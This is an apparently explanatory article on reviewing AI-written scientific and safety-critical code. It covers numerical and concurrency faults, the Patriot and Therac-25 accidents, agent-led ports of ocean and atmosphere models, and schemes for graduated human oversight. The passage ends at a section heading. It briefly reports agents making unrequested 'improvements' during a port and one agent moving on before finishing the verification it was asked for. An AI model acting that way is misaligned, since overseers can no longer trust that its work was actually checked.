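# Expert review of AI-generated code in scientific and safety-critical software

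## Why faults in this software are hard to see

In expert review of AI-generated code, people who understand what a program should compute or control check a version that a language model has written or translated. Such review matters most for scientific and safety-critical software. *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018) defines scientific software broadly as any software that serves a scientific purpose, from climate models to programs that map gene sequences. *SWE-205*, a page of NASA's software engineering handbook, classifies a program as safety-critical if it can cause or contribute to a hazard, controls or mitigates one, runs safety-critical functions, limits the damage afterwards, or detects a dangerous state and acts on it. The two kinds overlap. NASA also has its engineers ask whether a program processes data that people use to make safety-critical decisions,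 and many engineering simulations do.

In both scientific and safety-critical software, a wrong result can look right, and believing it has serious consequences. An ocean model with a slightly wrong mixing term, for example, still produces currents and a believable map of temperatures. Kanewala and Bieman, who reviewed 62 studies from before 2013, found reports of software packages for geoscientists that gave reasonable but essentially different answers, and of scientists who had to retract papers because of software faults. Some researchers thought they needed to change their physics, then discovered that the problem was a small mistake in the code.

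### Arithmetic, threads and graphics processors

A computer stores a number in a fixed count of binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer stores a nearby value. The difference, called the rounding error, is usually around the sixteenth digit and harmless, but some calculations magnify it. *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software* (Nguyen, Sundararajah and Gulzar, 2026) gives the quadratic formula as an example. When b is very large, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and most of the correct digits cancel. With a and c both equal to 1 and b equal to 3, standard 64-bit arithmetic gets the root nearer zero right to about fifteen digits. With b equal to 100 million, it returns −0.00000000745 instead of the correct −0.00000001. The formula is algebraically correct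 in both cases, and a test with b = 3 passes.

A process is a running program with its own memory. Threads are strands of work inside one process, and they share its memory. Suppose two threads each add one to a shared counter that stands at 7. If both read the 7 before either writes, both write 8, and one addition is lost. This fault, called a data race, happens only when the two reads are close enough together. A deadlock, another fault specific to concurrent code, occurs when each thread waits forever for a lock that another thread holds.

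A graphics processor, or GPU, runs thousands of threads at once, which suits jobs like updating the temperature at every point of an ocean grid. The threads finish in no fixed order, and the order in which numbers are added affects rounding. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the machine adds 0.1 and 0.2 first, and to 0.6 if it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first. So a correct program can give slightly different digits on a GPU. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a version of the ocean model FESOM2 that was moved onto GPUs. The new version matched its reference in every stored digit on an ordinary processor, but only statistically on a GPU. A tester who sees a difference in the last digits therefore has to decide whether it is harmless rounding or the first sign of a fault.

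### What a test compares against

Every test needs an oracle, something that decides whether an output is right. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) uses the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. A calendar can serve as the oracle for that function. For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, so testers use partial oracles instead. They may check a condition that any right answer must meet, such as that every reported leap year is divisible by 4. They may also run two programs that should agree and treat a disagreement as a possible bug. Partial oracles miss some wrong answers. For example, the divisibility check would not catch a function that wrongly reports 1900 as a leap year, because 1900 is divisible by 4.

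Faults are especially hard to see in scientific programs because people write many such programs to find answers that nobody has yet. Kanewala and Bieman add that some models have no single correct output for a given input, so the expected behaviour may depend on a domain expert's opinion. They also note that suitable tolerances are hard to choose when the arithmetic is complicated.

The easiest test oracle to obtain is the program's own past behaviour. A regression test records what the code does today and fails if a later version does something else. It catches drift well but cannot reveal a fault that was already there at the time of recording, as *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) explains. Running every line does not help much either. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original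 unchanged. A test can run every line and confirm the sorted result without checking whether the original changed. If somebody derives the expected results from an implementation that overwrites the original, the test will even fail when someone corrects the fault.

Verifying a program means checking that it solves its equations correctly, and validating it means checking that those equations describe the real system. A program that perfectly computes the swing of a frictionless pendulum passes verification but fails validation, because real pendulums slow down. Usage of the two terms varies between fields, and Kanewala and Bieman found that scientists often treat the code and the model as inseparable, testing the code to judge the model. A fault in the code can then look like an error in the model.

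An ordinary test is a short run on typical inputs, on the developer's machine. It misses arithmetic faults that appear only with unusual inputs or in long runs, concurrency faults that appear only under rare timing, and performance faults that appear only on a different machine. People were writing arithmetic and concurrency faults long before language models wrote any code.

### The Patriot clock

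On 25 February 1991 a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO, the office that audits the US government for Congress, published the official account, *Patriot Missile Defense*, in 1992.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To predict where a missile would next appear, the software had to turn that count into seconds, which meant multiplying by one tenth in registers only 24 bits long. According to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), too small by about one part in a million. Each tick therefore lost 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ of a second, or roughly 0.000000095 seconds. A hundred hours contain 3,600,000 ticks, and 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 gives 0.343 seconds. A Scud covers more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO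 worked out the effect on the range gate, the patch of sky in which the radar looks for the target next:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot system loses a Scud once its range gate has shifted by half the gate's width, which happens after about 20 hours of continuous running. Its designers had expected it to run for only a few hours in one place, and the fault hardly shows in that time.

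The slow clock cannot be the whole explanation, though. Skeel, a computer scientist writing in July 1992, pointed out that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them, which is a negligible error. On his account, the clock error became lethal when programmers adapting the Patriot to fast missiles added a more accurate conversion routine but missed some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The software then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole error of a third of a second in the result. Skeel does not say who told him this, so his account is less well supported than the clock arithmetic, which GAO checked against the machine instructions. He also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

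On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after 8 hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their systems that long, but they still wrote a fix and released it on 16 February. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could cause trouble, without saying how long that was. They could have worked out the number by simple proportion (20 percent in 8 hours, so 50 percent in 20), and users could have reset the clock with a restart of 60 to 90 seconds every few hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud came, and the fix arrived the next day.

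### The Therac-25 and the fast typist

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine from the Canadian company AECL that could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. It massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. The best-understood accidents happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs them in detail.

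The software ran several tasks side by side. One read the keyboard, another set up the beam, and a third moved the turntable that placed the right equipment in the beam's path. They communicated through shared variables with no real synchronisation. Once the operator had entered a treatment mode, the beam task looked up the matching settings and began to set the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds. It was supposed to check for edits during that time, but the delay routine ran several times, about once for each magnet, and the first run cleared the flag that made it check. If an operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e" for electron and returned to the bottom of the screen within those seconds, the turntable task registered the change but the beam task did not. The screen showed the corrected prescription while the turntable and the beam were set for different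 treatments, and no part of the software appears to have compared them.

The first Tyler patient should have received 180 rads but, according to later simulations, received 16,500 to 25,000 in under a second. The console showed an underdose. AECL engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the error message and suggested an electrical fault. The machine went back into service on 7 April and fatally overdosed a second patient on 11 April. The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, then found the cause by working with the operator until they could reproduce the message. It depended on typing speed, and Hager had to practise to type fast enough. An AECL engineer who tried the next day also failed until Hager told him to type faster.

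By then the centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years. *Therac-25 software development and design*, a sidebar by Leveson and Turner, reports that AECL's quality assurance manager told users the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When they pressed him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. Hours of use are weak evidence about a fault that occurs only when a practised typist corrects a particular slip. One person wrote the software over several years, and the investigators could learn nothing about his background, so it is hard to say whether this was "expert" code.

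A different fault caused a later overdose at Yakima, Washington. The program added one to a shared variable on every pass through a setup routine, and it checked the position of the equipment in the beam only when that variable was not zero. The variable was a single byte, which cannot hold a value above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. Leveson and Turner explain that the accident occurred when the operator happened to press "set" at precisely that moment.

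### Another machine

Unlike the faults behind the two accidents, a performance fault leaves a program's answers right but makes it run very slowly on one computer when it runs well on another. Such faults matter in science because some calculations are only worth starting if they will finish. Koldunov and colleagues needed their ocean model to simulate one to two years per day. At one year per day, a simulated century takes just over three months. On a machine where the same code runs at a quarter of that speed, it takes more than a year, even though no correctness test fails. They also mention an earlier effort that moved parts of the model to GPUs and made individual kernels much faster, but the code was hard to maintain and not straightforward to port to other machines.

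The same fault can have different effects on different machines. When clinics simulated the Therac-25 fault, the doses varied enormously because the software had tuned the pulse rate differently on each machine. The older Therac-20 contained the same data-entry bug. At the University of Chicago, the bug blew fuses whenever a new class of students began making odd edits at the console, but it hurt nobody because separate protective circuits kept the beam off.

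### Coding agents, and three jobs called review

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands, edits code and reacts to the results over many steps. The cycle in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* is typical: gather context, take action, verify the results and repeat. In the simplest arrangement in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the cycle ends when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. Agents now take on work as large as the FESOM2 port, in which Koldunov and colleagues had one translate about 74,000 lines of Fortran that simulate the ocean and its sea ice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the usual measure of agents, rates them by how long their tasks would take a human expert. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

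When an agent verifies its code, it can catch only the faults that its tests expose. If the tests are short runs on typical inputs on one machine, the code can pass them all and still contain a fault like the one in the Patriot missile system's clock, whose error grew the longer the system ran. If the agent derived the tests from its own code, they can detect later changes in the program's behavior but can't show that the behavior was right to begin with.

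Many teams now let agents do the reviewing too. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In it, 47 percent said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, which covers software in general. It is also unclear from the figures what respondents meant by "review", since the word covers three jobs.

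Setting the specification means deciding what the program must do, under what conditions, and what would count as wrong. Reading the code means following it to see whether it does that. Accepting the result means deciding from tests and trial runs that the program may go into use. The Patriot's specification needed to state how many hours the system had to run without failing. A careful reader of the code might have noticed that some time conversions did not call the new routine. Whoever accepted the modified software could have asked for an endurance run, which the Army carried out after the war.

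There is disagreement about which task most needs an expert. Looking back after thirty years of accident investigations, Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements and hardly any from coding errors. If she is right, an expert would be more useful checking requirements than reading code. She gives no count, and the Therac-25 faults would ordinarily be called coding errors. But one of those faults supports her view, because the same bug only blew fuses in a machine in Chicago, yet killed people in another machine whose designers had left the protection to software.

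In a translation, the old program already serves as most of the specification, so the expert's effort moves to the other two jobs. In the FESOM2 port, Koldunov and colleagues had the agent translate and debug the code and build test harnesses. They set the strategy, reviewed the plans and code changes, approved the few deliberate departures from the original, and caught the subtle errors in physics and validation. An earlier attempt at the port had failed because small "improvements" to the code piled up, each of which produced plausible output.

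## Deciding which code an expert must review

A coding agent can write code faster than anyone can read it. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro, 2026) describes how the agent Claude Code moved NICAM, a model of the global atmosphere, from Fortran to C++ with Kokkos, a library that lets the same source code run on graphics processors from several makers. The agent worked through about 140,000 lines of Fortran and wrote about 35,000 lines of C++, while the team directed it and checked the results. The two main limits on progress were the team's capacity to inspect the code and the usage cap on their subscription.

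The team did not record their working hours, but they had the agent count messages. Over 23 active days they gave 797 instructions, about 35 a day, and the agent sent 6,007 messages. Only 355 of the instructions concerned the porting itself. The other 442 were for reviewing and revising the code and verifying the model. The count leaves out days that people spent only on review, so it understates their effort. But this was the team's first port of this size with an agent, and they believe they could have skipped some of the confirmations they asked for.

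A common rule of thumb is to review no more than 200 lines of code an hour. At that speed, reading all the new NICAM code once would take about 175 hours. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), a survey of people who write research software, 84 percent of respondents spent at most five hours a week on review. A reviewer working alone for five hours a week would need about 35 weeks to read the NICAM code.

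The same shortage appears in ordinary companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they enter the shared code. By April 2026 the average developer was writing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI may not account for all of that increase, since comparing developers who took up AI with colleagues in the same months showed a smaller gain of about 1.5 times.

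The number of pull requests at the firm tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that human reviewers commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. Over the same period, the share reviewed by automated tools rose from 19 to 84 percent.

The share of changes that the firm later reverted did not rise. But a team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, and He and colleagues warn that reverts miss many defects. Errors in scientific software are harder to notice than failures in customer-support software, because no user complains when a simulated current is slightly too warm. The firm's gains were also small and statistically uncertain in code from before 2022, and many scientific programs are much older than that.

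Human review has also decreased elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with public AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier rate on changes with traceable AI use, and to 46 percent on other changes.

### How many faults reviewers catch

Reviewers missed plenty of faults before AI began generating code. The programmer and author Mark Seemann notes in *Releasing AI-generated software* (2026) that some research ranks code review among the more effective ways of catching bugs, but some errors slip past even critical and systematic readers. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should take over inspection, cites a Microsoft study that found reviews poor at catching deep logic errors and more useful for spreading knowledge among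 colleagues.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers ten short functions each. Each function came with an assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the result and raises an error if it is not. Language models had written the assertions, some right and some wrong. The programmers judged 74 percent of the right ones correctly but only 49 percent of the wrong ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was the same for both, around 4 out of 5.

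One of the functions returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. Its faulty assertion looks plausible but keeps repeats from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it requires [1, 1] and fails on the correct answer, [1]. Comments in plain English did not help people spot such errors. People made worse judgements with poor comments than with good ones, and they were more confident with poor comments than with none. These functions were a few lines long and had documentation stating what they should do, whereas scientific code is often longer and lacks such documentation.

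The evidence that people trust machines too much is mixed. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey in which 64.9 percent of reviewers said they start with less trust in an AI-written pull request than in a human one. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether such suspicion changes behaviour. They tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners who each reviewed four files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a language model. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for up to 60 percent longer, but the length of their eye movements, which indicates how closely someone reads, did not change. The researchers had planted faults to make the task realistic but did not score who found them, so it is not known whether the extra time helped.

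Reviewers also seem to become less suspicious of agents' code as they review more of it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyses 11,429 reviews of such code by 400 repeat reviewers. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines. The changes had not become smaller, and approvals of human-written changes fell in the same projects. The approval rate rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with time, which counts against the explanation that the agents had improved. More approvals do not necessarily mean more mistakes, however, because some reviewers may have learned which changes are safe.

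In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, a quarter said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Another 45 percent said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors. All but one respondent had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, although most programmers have probably accepted such code from colleagues too.

Large changes make review harder. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which reviews of larger pull requests were less effective and attention dropped towards the later files. At He and colleagues' firm, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) say the volume and size of AI-written changes cause fatigue and lead to shallow or skipped reviews.

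Other models can do some of the review, but how well they do it depends heavily on the code. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six models reviewed benchmark programs whose labels researchers had audited. With a simple prompt, the models accepted about 1 percent of the faulty programs and rejected 10.6 percent of the correct ones. Results on real pull requests are much worse. The best systems in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found about a third of the known defects, and the paper recommends letting them assist human reviewers but not decide what gets merged. One product's comments were useful 78 percent of the time, but it found only 8.1 percent of the defects.

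Combining expert review with language-model review does not reliably fix the shortcomings of either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews from a language model. The developers found a larger number of minor faults but not of serious ones, and they saved no time.

None of these experiments had an oceanographer review ocean code. They show that programmers in general miss many faults, but they do not measure how much a domain expert's knowledge would help.

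### Three questions for each change

A team with limited expert time has to use it on code whose faults nothing else would catch. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) uses the term "trust calibration" for the skill of matching the amount of review each segment of code gets to its risk. The framework is based on design work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 professionals. It proposes tools that still need to be built, so there is no evidence yet that it catches more faults.

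Meta has tried something similar on a large scale. *Trusted Automated Programming* (Păsăreanu, Roychoudhury and Singla, 2025) summarises a talk by Rui Abreu on models trained on past outages to predict which changes are likely to cause another. Holding back a relatively small share of changes caught a significant share of those that led to outages. This works because outages are hard to miss and so leave a record to train on, whereas a fault like the one in the Patriot's clock leaves none until it kills someone.

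For scientific and safety-critical code, a team can do most of the sorting with three questions:

- How bad would an undetected fault be?
- Would an existing automatic check fail if the code were wrong?
- Can the change be undone?

The question about harm concerns the worst plausible use of the code, because a script written for a quick look at data may end up producing the main figure in a paper.

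Teams are most likely to be too generous when they answer the question about checks. To test their answer, they can break the code on purpose, for instance by flipping a sign or removing a term, and see whether any check fails. A long list of passing tests is not enough. Mutation testing automates this process by making many small changes to a program and counting how many the tests detect. If the team does not know whether a check would fail, it should assume that none would.

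Undoing the consequences of a code change is harder than restoring the old code. A team can restore an earlier version of a climate model in a minute, but engineers may already have built a flood defence influenced by a paper that relied on the changed code.

If an error in the code would cause only minor, reversible harm, no expert needs to read the code. If the harm would be serious but a check would catch the error, the expert should examine where the check's reference result comes from, how much difference it tolerates and what conditions it covers. If the harm would be serious and no check would catch the error, the expert has to read the code. If the consequences cannot be undone, an expert should approve the change before anyone uses it, however good the checks are.

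| Change | Harm from an unnoticed fault | Would an existing check fail? | Can it be undone? | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting script for a group meeting | Small | No, but most errors are visible in the plot | Yes | Nothing |
| Converter between two file formats | Moderate | Yes, if a test converts files back and compares them with the originals | Yes, while the originals exist | Approves the test |
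| Script that deletes old raw measurements | Serious | Only if the team tries it on a copy first | No | Reads it and approves the run |
| Existing ocean routine, translated for graphics processors | Serious | Usually, because the old routine supplies reference results | Partly: the team can repeat runs but not unpublish findings | Sets tolerances and test conditions, and reads what the tests do not reach |
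| New formula for mixing in an ocean model | Serious | Probably not | Partly, as above | Works out what the formula should do and reads every line |
| Flight-control loop | Possible loss of an aircraft | In part: simulations cover only the conditions that somebody thought of | No | Sets the requirements, reads the code and accepts the result |

These answers are typical, but they can change. The two ocean changes could involve almost identical code and do equal damage if wrong, yet they need different amounts of reading because only one can be compared with a trusted program. A team can therefore reduce the reading by building a check. For example, if somebody works out an exact solution for a simplified ocean, the team can test the new mixing formula against it.

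### Graduated oversight in regulated fields

Banks, hospitals and energy companies have to show a regulator that people oversee important decisions. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a way to do this for AI-written code without having people review all of it. There are three levels:

- **Tier 1:** a person approves the agent's approach before it writes any code, then reviews the evidence and authorises the release.
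- **Tier 2:** the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves the release.
- **Tier 3:** the agent's code goes into use automatically once it passes its tests. Software monitors it afterwards and alerts a person if something looks wrong.

Four properties of a task determine its tier: whether a regulator requires human oversight of the function, how directly the code affects customers, whether a release can be rolled back without harming them, and how sensitive the data are. Kang's algorithm applies the following rules in order and stops at the first match. Code for a function on the regulator's list goes to Tier 1. Code that affects customers directly goes to Tier 2, as does code that affects them indirectly and either uses personal data or cannot be rolled back. Any remaining task whose classification is uncertain goes to Tier 1. Code that a listed function depends on goes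 to Tier 1 or Tier 2, based on how close the link is. Everything else goes to Tier 3. In Kang's bank example, a new threshold for approving loans is Tier 1, a change to the transfer screen in the mobile app is Tier 2, and an extra field in an internal log is Tier 3.

The order of the rules contradicts one of the main claims in Kang's proposal, that an uncertain classification always moves a task up to Tier 1. The rule for customer-facing code comes before the test for uncertainty, so if the classifier cannot tell whether some customer-facing code affects loan approval, the algorithm assigns Tier 2 and stops. Moving the uncertainty test to the top would fix this.

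The evidence for the scheme is thin. No organisation has reported using it, and Kang had yet to carry out a planned consultation with five to eight practitioners. The main result, that teams would keep 84 to 97 percent of the speed of unsupervised agents, comes from multiplying assumed numbers. The central estimate of 91 percent assumes that 70 percent of tasks fall in Tier 3 and run at 98 percent of full speed, 20 percent fall in Tier 2 and run at 85 percent, and 10 percent fall in Tier 1 and run at 55 percent. The calculation does not include how many faults the reviewers would catch.

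Kang also lets a type of task move down a tier after 20 clean releases in a row, if reviewers reject fewer than 5 percent of the changes and a compliance officer agrees. A low rejection rate could mean that the code is good, or that reviewers have got used to approving it, as in *Habituation at the Gate*. Kang does list fatigue as a threat and suggests tracking how long reviews take.

The larger gap for science is that none of the four properties concerns whether a test would catch a fault. A new mixing formula in an ocean model affects no customers, uses no personal data and is easy to roll back. Unless somebody adds ocean physics to the list of protected functions, the formula goes to Tier 3, where nobody reviews it and the monitoring software has no correct answer to compare its output with.

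### The case for not reading the code

Some programmers have drawn the opposite lesson from the shortage of reviewers. On 23 July 2026 Robert C. Martin, who wrote the well-known programming guide *Clean Code*, announced that he no longer read any of the code his agents wrote, saying this was the only way to benefit from their speed. Instead, he constrained the agents with unit tests, scenarios in structured English, quality metrics, mutation testing and other methods. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes his comparison with a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Programmers do not check a compiler's output, and Martin had learned to trust a well-constrained agent in the same way, "within limits". *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026), by an engineer who started programming in 1981 and led teams that built parts of Windows Media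 Center, supports his position.

Martin's practice soon changed. Goldsmith (2026) reports in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* that on 19 August Martin wrote that he "barely" looked at the code and that controlling the agents was hard work that drew on all his engineering skill. A few days later he described a loop in which one agent runs the program and reports problems, another fixes them, and another audits the fixes. Seemann points out that by October Martin had also retreated from the system of constraints he had praised in July. This is one expert's routine, and it changed every few weeks, so it is weak evidence for any particular way of working.

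Seemann had doubted the value of AI-written tests in January, in *ai generated tests as ceremony* (2026). His first reaction to Martin was to ask how anyone could know that unread code is correct. He then conceded that reading code had never guaranteed its correctness either. Programmers misread code and forget to write tests, so it is unfair to demand perfection from agents, which only have to do better than people. Seemann sees no inherent barrier to this, though he does not claim that agents already do better.

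His remaining worry is blame. Many errors can be fixed with a correction and an apology, but some destroy a spacecraft or kill a patient, and a court can imprison the person who approved the release but not the language model that wrote the code. In *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026) he gives the example of James Robert Liang, an engineer who went to prison over the Volkswagen emissions scandal. That case involved deliberate cheating, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat an honest mistake in code that nobody read. Still, it gives whoever approves a release a reason to want more evidence than passed tests.

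Martin's approach works best when somebody knows the right answers. A shop can state exactly what discount a basket of goods should get, and a test can check it, but nobody knows what the temperature of the deep Atlantic will be in 2060. Mutation testing does not solve this problem, because it measures whether the tests detect changes to the program, and a program that was wrong from the start can still score very well.

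The comparison with compilers fails at the same point. A compiler starts from source code whose meaning is defined by a language standard, so its makers can test the output against that definition, whereas an agent often starts from a few sentences of English that leave most of the program's behaviour unspecified. The comparison works better when the agent is translating an existing program, because the old program defines what the new one should compute.

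Seemann's standard also depends on being able to detect errors, because finding out whether agents make fewer than people requires counting both. If a program's errors stay hidden, code from either can appear flawless for years.

A small set of experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) illustrates what can go wrong when models review such code. Each experiment used five functions, each with one planted bug. AI reviewers were good at finding textbook bugs, such as a leap-year function that ignores the rule for centuries. With bugs that broke the conventions of a specialist field, their success ranged from 0 to 100 percent. One function used the wrong interpolation method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five reviews, the model criticized the sorting of the data instead and declared the function correct. An AI agent ran these experiments on a handful of examples,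 so the percentages mean little. The interpolation failure is still easy to understand, because the code was a sound implementation of the wrong method. To notice that, a reviewer has to know which method the field uses or find it in a specification.

A domain expert may be able to find faults without reading the code line by line. In the NICAM port, the unit tests did not catch a missing step in setting up the surface temperature. The team found it only by comparing a short run of the whole model with the original. For code without a good test oracle, an expert should first look for a comparison that would expose a fault, and read the code line by line if there is none.

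## Setting up a legacy translation so that it can be checked

A team that translates an old program can check the new version against it. But if the team changes the language, rearranges the calculation and adds parallelism all at once, it may not be able to tell why the two programs disagree.

### Why teams are leaving Fortran

Many weather, climate and plasma models are written in Fortran, a language from the 1950s. In *An evaluation of risks associated with relying on Fortran*, Shipman and Randles (2023) considered what could go wrong if Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, kept critical codes in Fortran for another fifteen years. They thought the codes were very unlikely to run poorly on future ordinary processors, but likely (a 55 to 80 percent chance) to run poorly on GPUs. Fortran compilers for GPUs were late and incomplete, and the language had no equivalent of Kokkos.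 They also worried about hiring, since a job site listed 1,299 US posts that mentioned Fortran and 47,919 that mentioned C++.

One reviewer of the assessment disagreed, arguing that $10 million spent on a better compiler would be negligible compared with the cost of replacing the laboratory's Fortran. Coding agents have since cut part of that cost. Ren and colleagues report that the model usage for the NICAM port would have cost about $5,600 at list prices, excluding the time of the people who directed and reviewed the work.

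Other teams have more specific reasons for translating their code. ORB5, a Fortran program that simulates fusion plasmas, was hard to move to new machines because it relied on one manufacturer's compiler (Sadr, Lanti and colleagues, *ORB5X*, 2026). Lahlou, Hawkins and Gentine wanted a land-surface model in JAX, a Python library that can automatically calculate how each of the model's outputs responds to each parameter (*Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks*, 2026).

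### From single functions to whole models

Early attempts to translate Fortran with language models used short pieces of code. *Creating a Dataset for High-Performance Computing Code Translation using LLMs* (2023) scored translations by how closely they resembled reference translations. A program with one wrong sign can score well on this measure. *Fortran2CPP* (2024) compiled and ran its translations, but it left out Fortran code that was longer than about 600 tokens (word fragments) or relied on other files. Even so, only 29.6 percent of the conversions succeeded. An early trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory started with datasets of 1,000 to 1,200 lines.

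In *LLM-Assisted Translation of Legacy FORTRAN Codes to C++*, Ranasinghe, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked freely downloadable models to translate each of 344 small programs up to 128 times. Every model made errors, and the team concluded that a person still had to be involved. Their comparison of outputs was also lenient because it rounded numbers to four decimal places.

Those success rates are out of date. In October 2026, Linck, Dennis and colleagues tested four models on a small scheme that calculates how rain forms in warm clouds (*Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX*). With automatic testing and repair, all four produced translations that matched the Fortran to nearly the full precision of the arithmetic. Better models explain only part of the improvement, because one of the four, Qwen2.5-32B, dates from 2024.

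By then other teams had moved on to whole models. In June 2026 Lahlou and colleagues reported their translation of a 19,000-line land-surface model, and Koldunov and colleagues reported the port of FESOM2. The ports of ORB5 and NICAM followed within months. At this scale, pieces that are each translated correctly may still not work together. The land model's modules had passed their own tests, but joining them exposed arrays with mismatched shapes and modules that numbered the same elements differently.

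### Choosing one configuration

FESOM2 can run as any of many ocean models, depending on its settings files, its compilation options and the defaults written into the code. For example, it has two implementations of its main vertical-mixing scheme, and one setting determines which runs. The agent often guessed wrongly about which options were active. It tended to follow plausible code that the experiment never used, or to copy a default value that the settings file overrode.

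Koldunov and colleagues therefore fixed a single configuration, similar to those many ocean models use in international comparisons, and translated only the code it needed. This cut the task from about 269,000 lines of Fortran to 74,000. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, translated these into about 20,000 lines of C, a simpler language than C++, and then translated the C into about 31,000 lines of C++ with Kokkos.

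Choosing one configuration also gave the team a single reference run to compare against, but it left every other option untested. The NICAM port covers one configuration of its atmosphere model too, and it stops with an error if a user selects an untranslated option.

Within the chosen configuration, the team built the simulated ocean in phases, and each phase had to pass a test that an oceanographer would recognise. The first version had constant temperature and salinity and no wind. Water at rest had to stay at rest, and a bump in the sea surface had to travel outwards as a wave at the expected speed. Later phases added wind, realistic coastlines, multiple processes, sea ice and the effect of small eddies. Whenever the team added physics, they also added a switch to turn it off, so they could confirm that the earlier results had not changed.

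### Keeping the plan in files

A port of this size takes many sessions. Claude Code carries some notes from one session to the next, but not enough for this project, and it becomes slower and less reliable in very long sessions. The team therefore kept the project's state in ordinary files beside the code. Before each major step, the agent wrote a plan that divided the work into subtasks small enough for a short session. A lessons file listed mistakes and their fixes. At the end of every session, the agent wrote a handoff file with the current state, the reference run to compare against and the next task.

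The plans gave the experts something to review before any code existed, though the agent could act without asking permission for each step. It is unclear how much expert time this took, because Koldunov and colleagues count the days on which the code changed (10 for the C version and 7 for the C++ version) but not the hours people spent.

Hoshino, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting*, tested the value of persistent files in a small experiment. They were moving CReSS, a Japanese weather model, to GPUs, and had Claude Code build standalone tests for 15 kernels (small, heavily used pieces of computation). In five runs, the agent could reread the full instructions in every session, and all five succeeded. In another five, only the first session received the full instructions and later sessions relied on a progress report; three of these succeeded. In one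 failed run, the progress report no longer included the rule for recovering from a crash, and the agent kept changing code that was not at fault. In the other, the agent tried to move on before verifying all 15 kernels.

Ten runs are too few to establish whether persistent files prevent failures. If two of the ten were going to fail regardless, both would land in the group without the files about 22 percent of the time by chance. The files may also have helped the agent follow the procedural instructions, which it did in four of the five runs with the files and only one of the five without.

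### No improvements allowed

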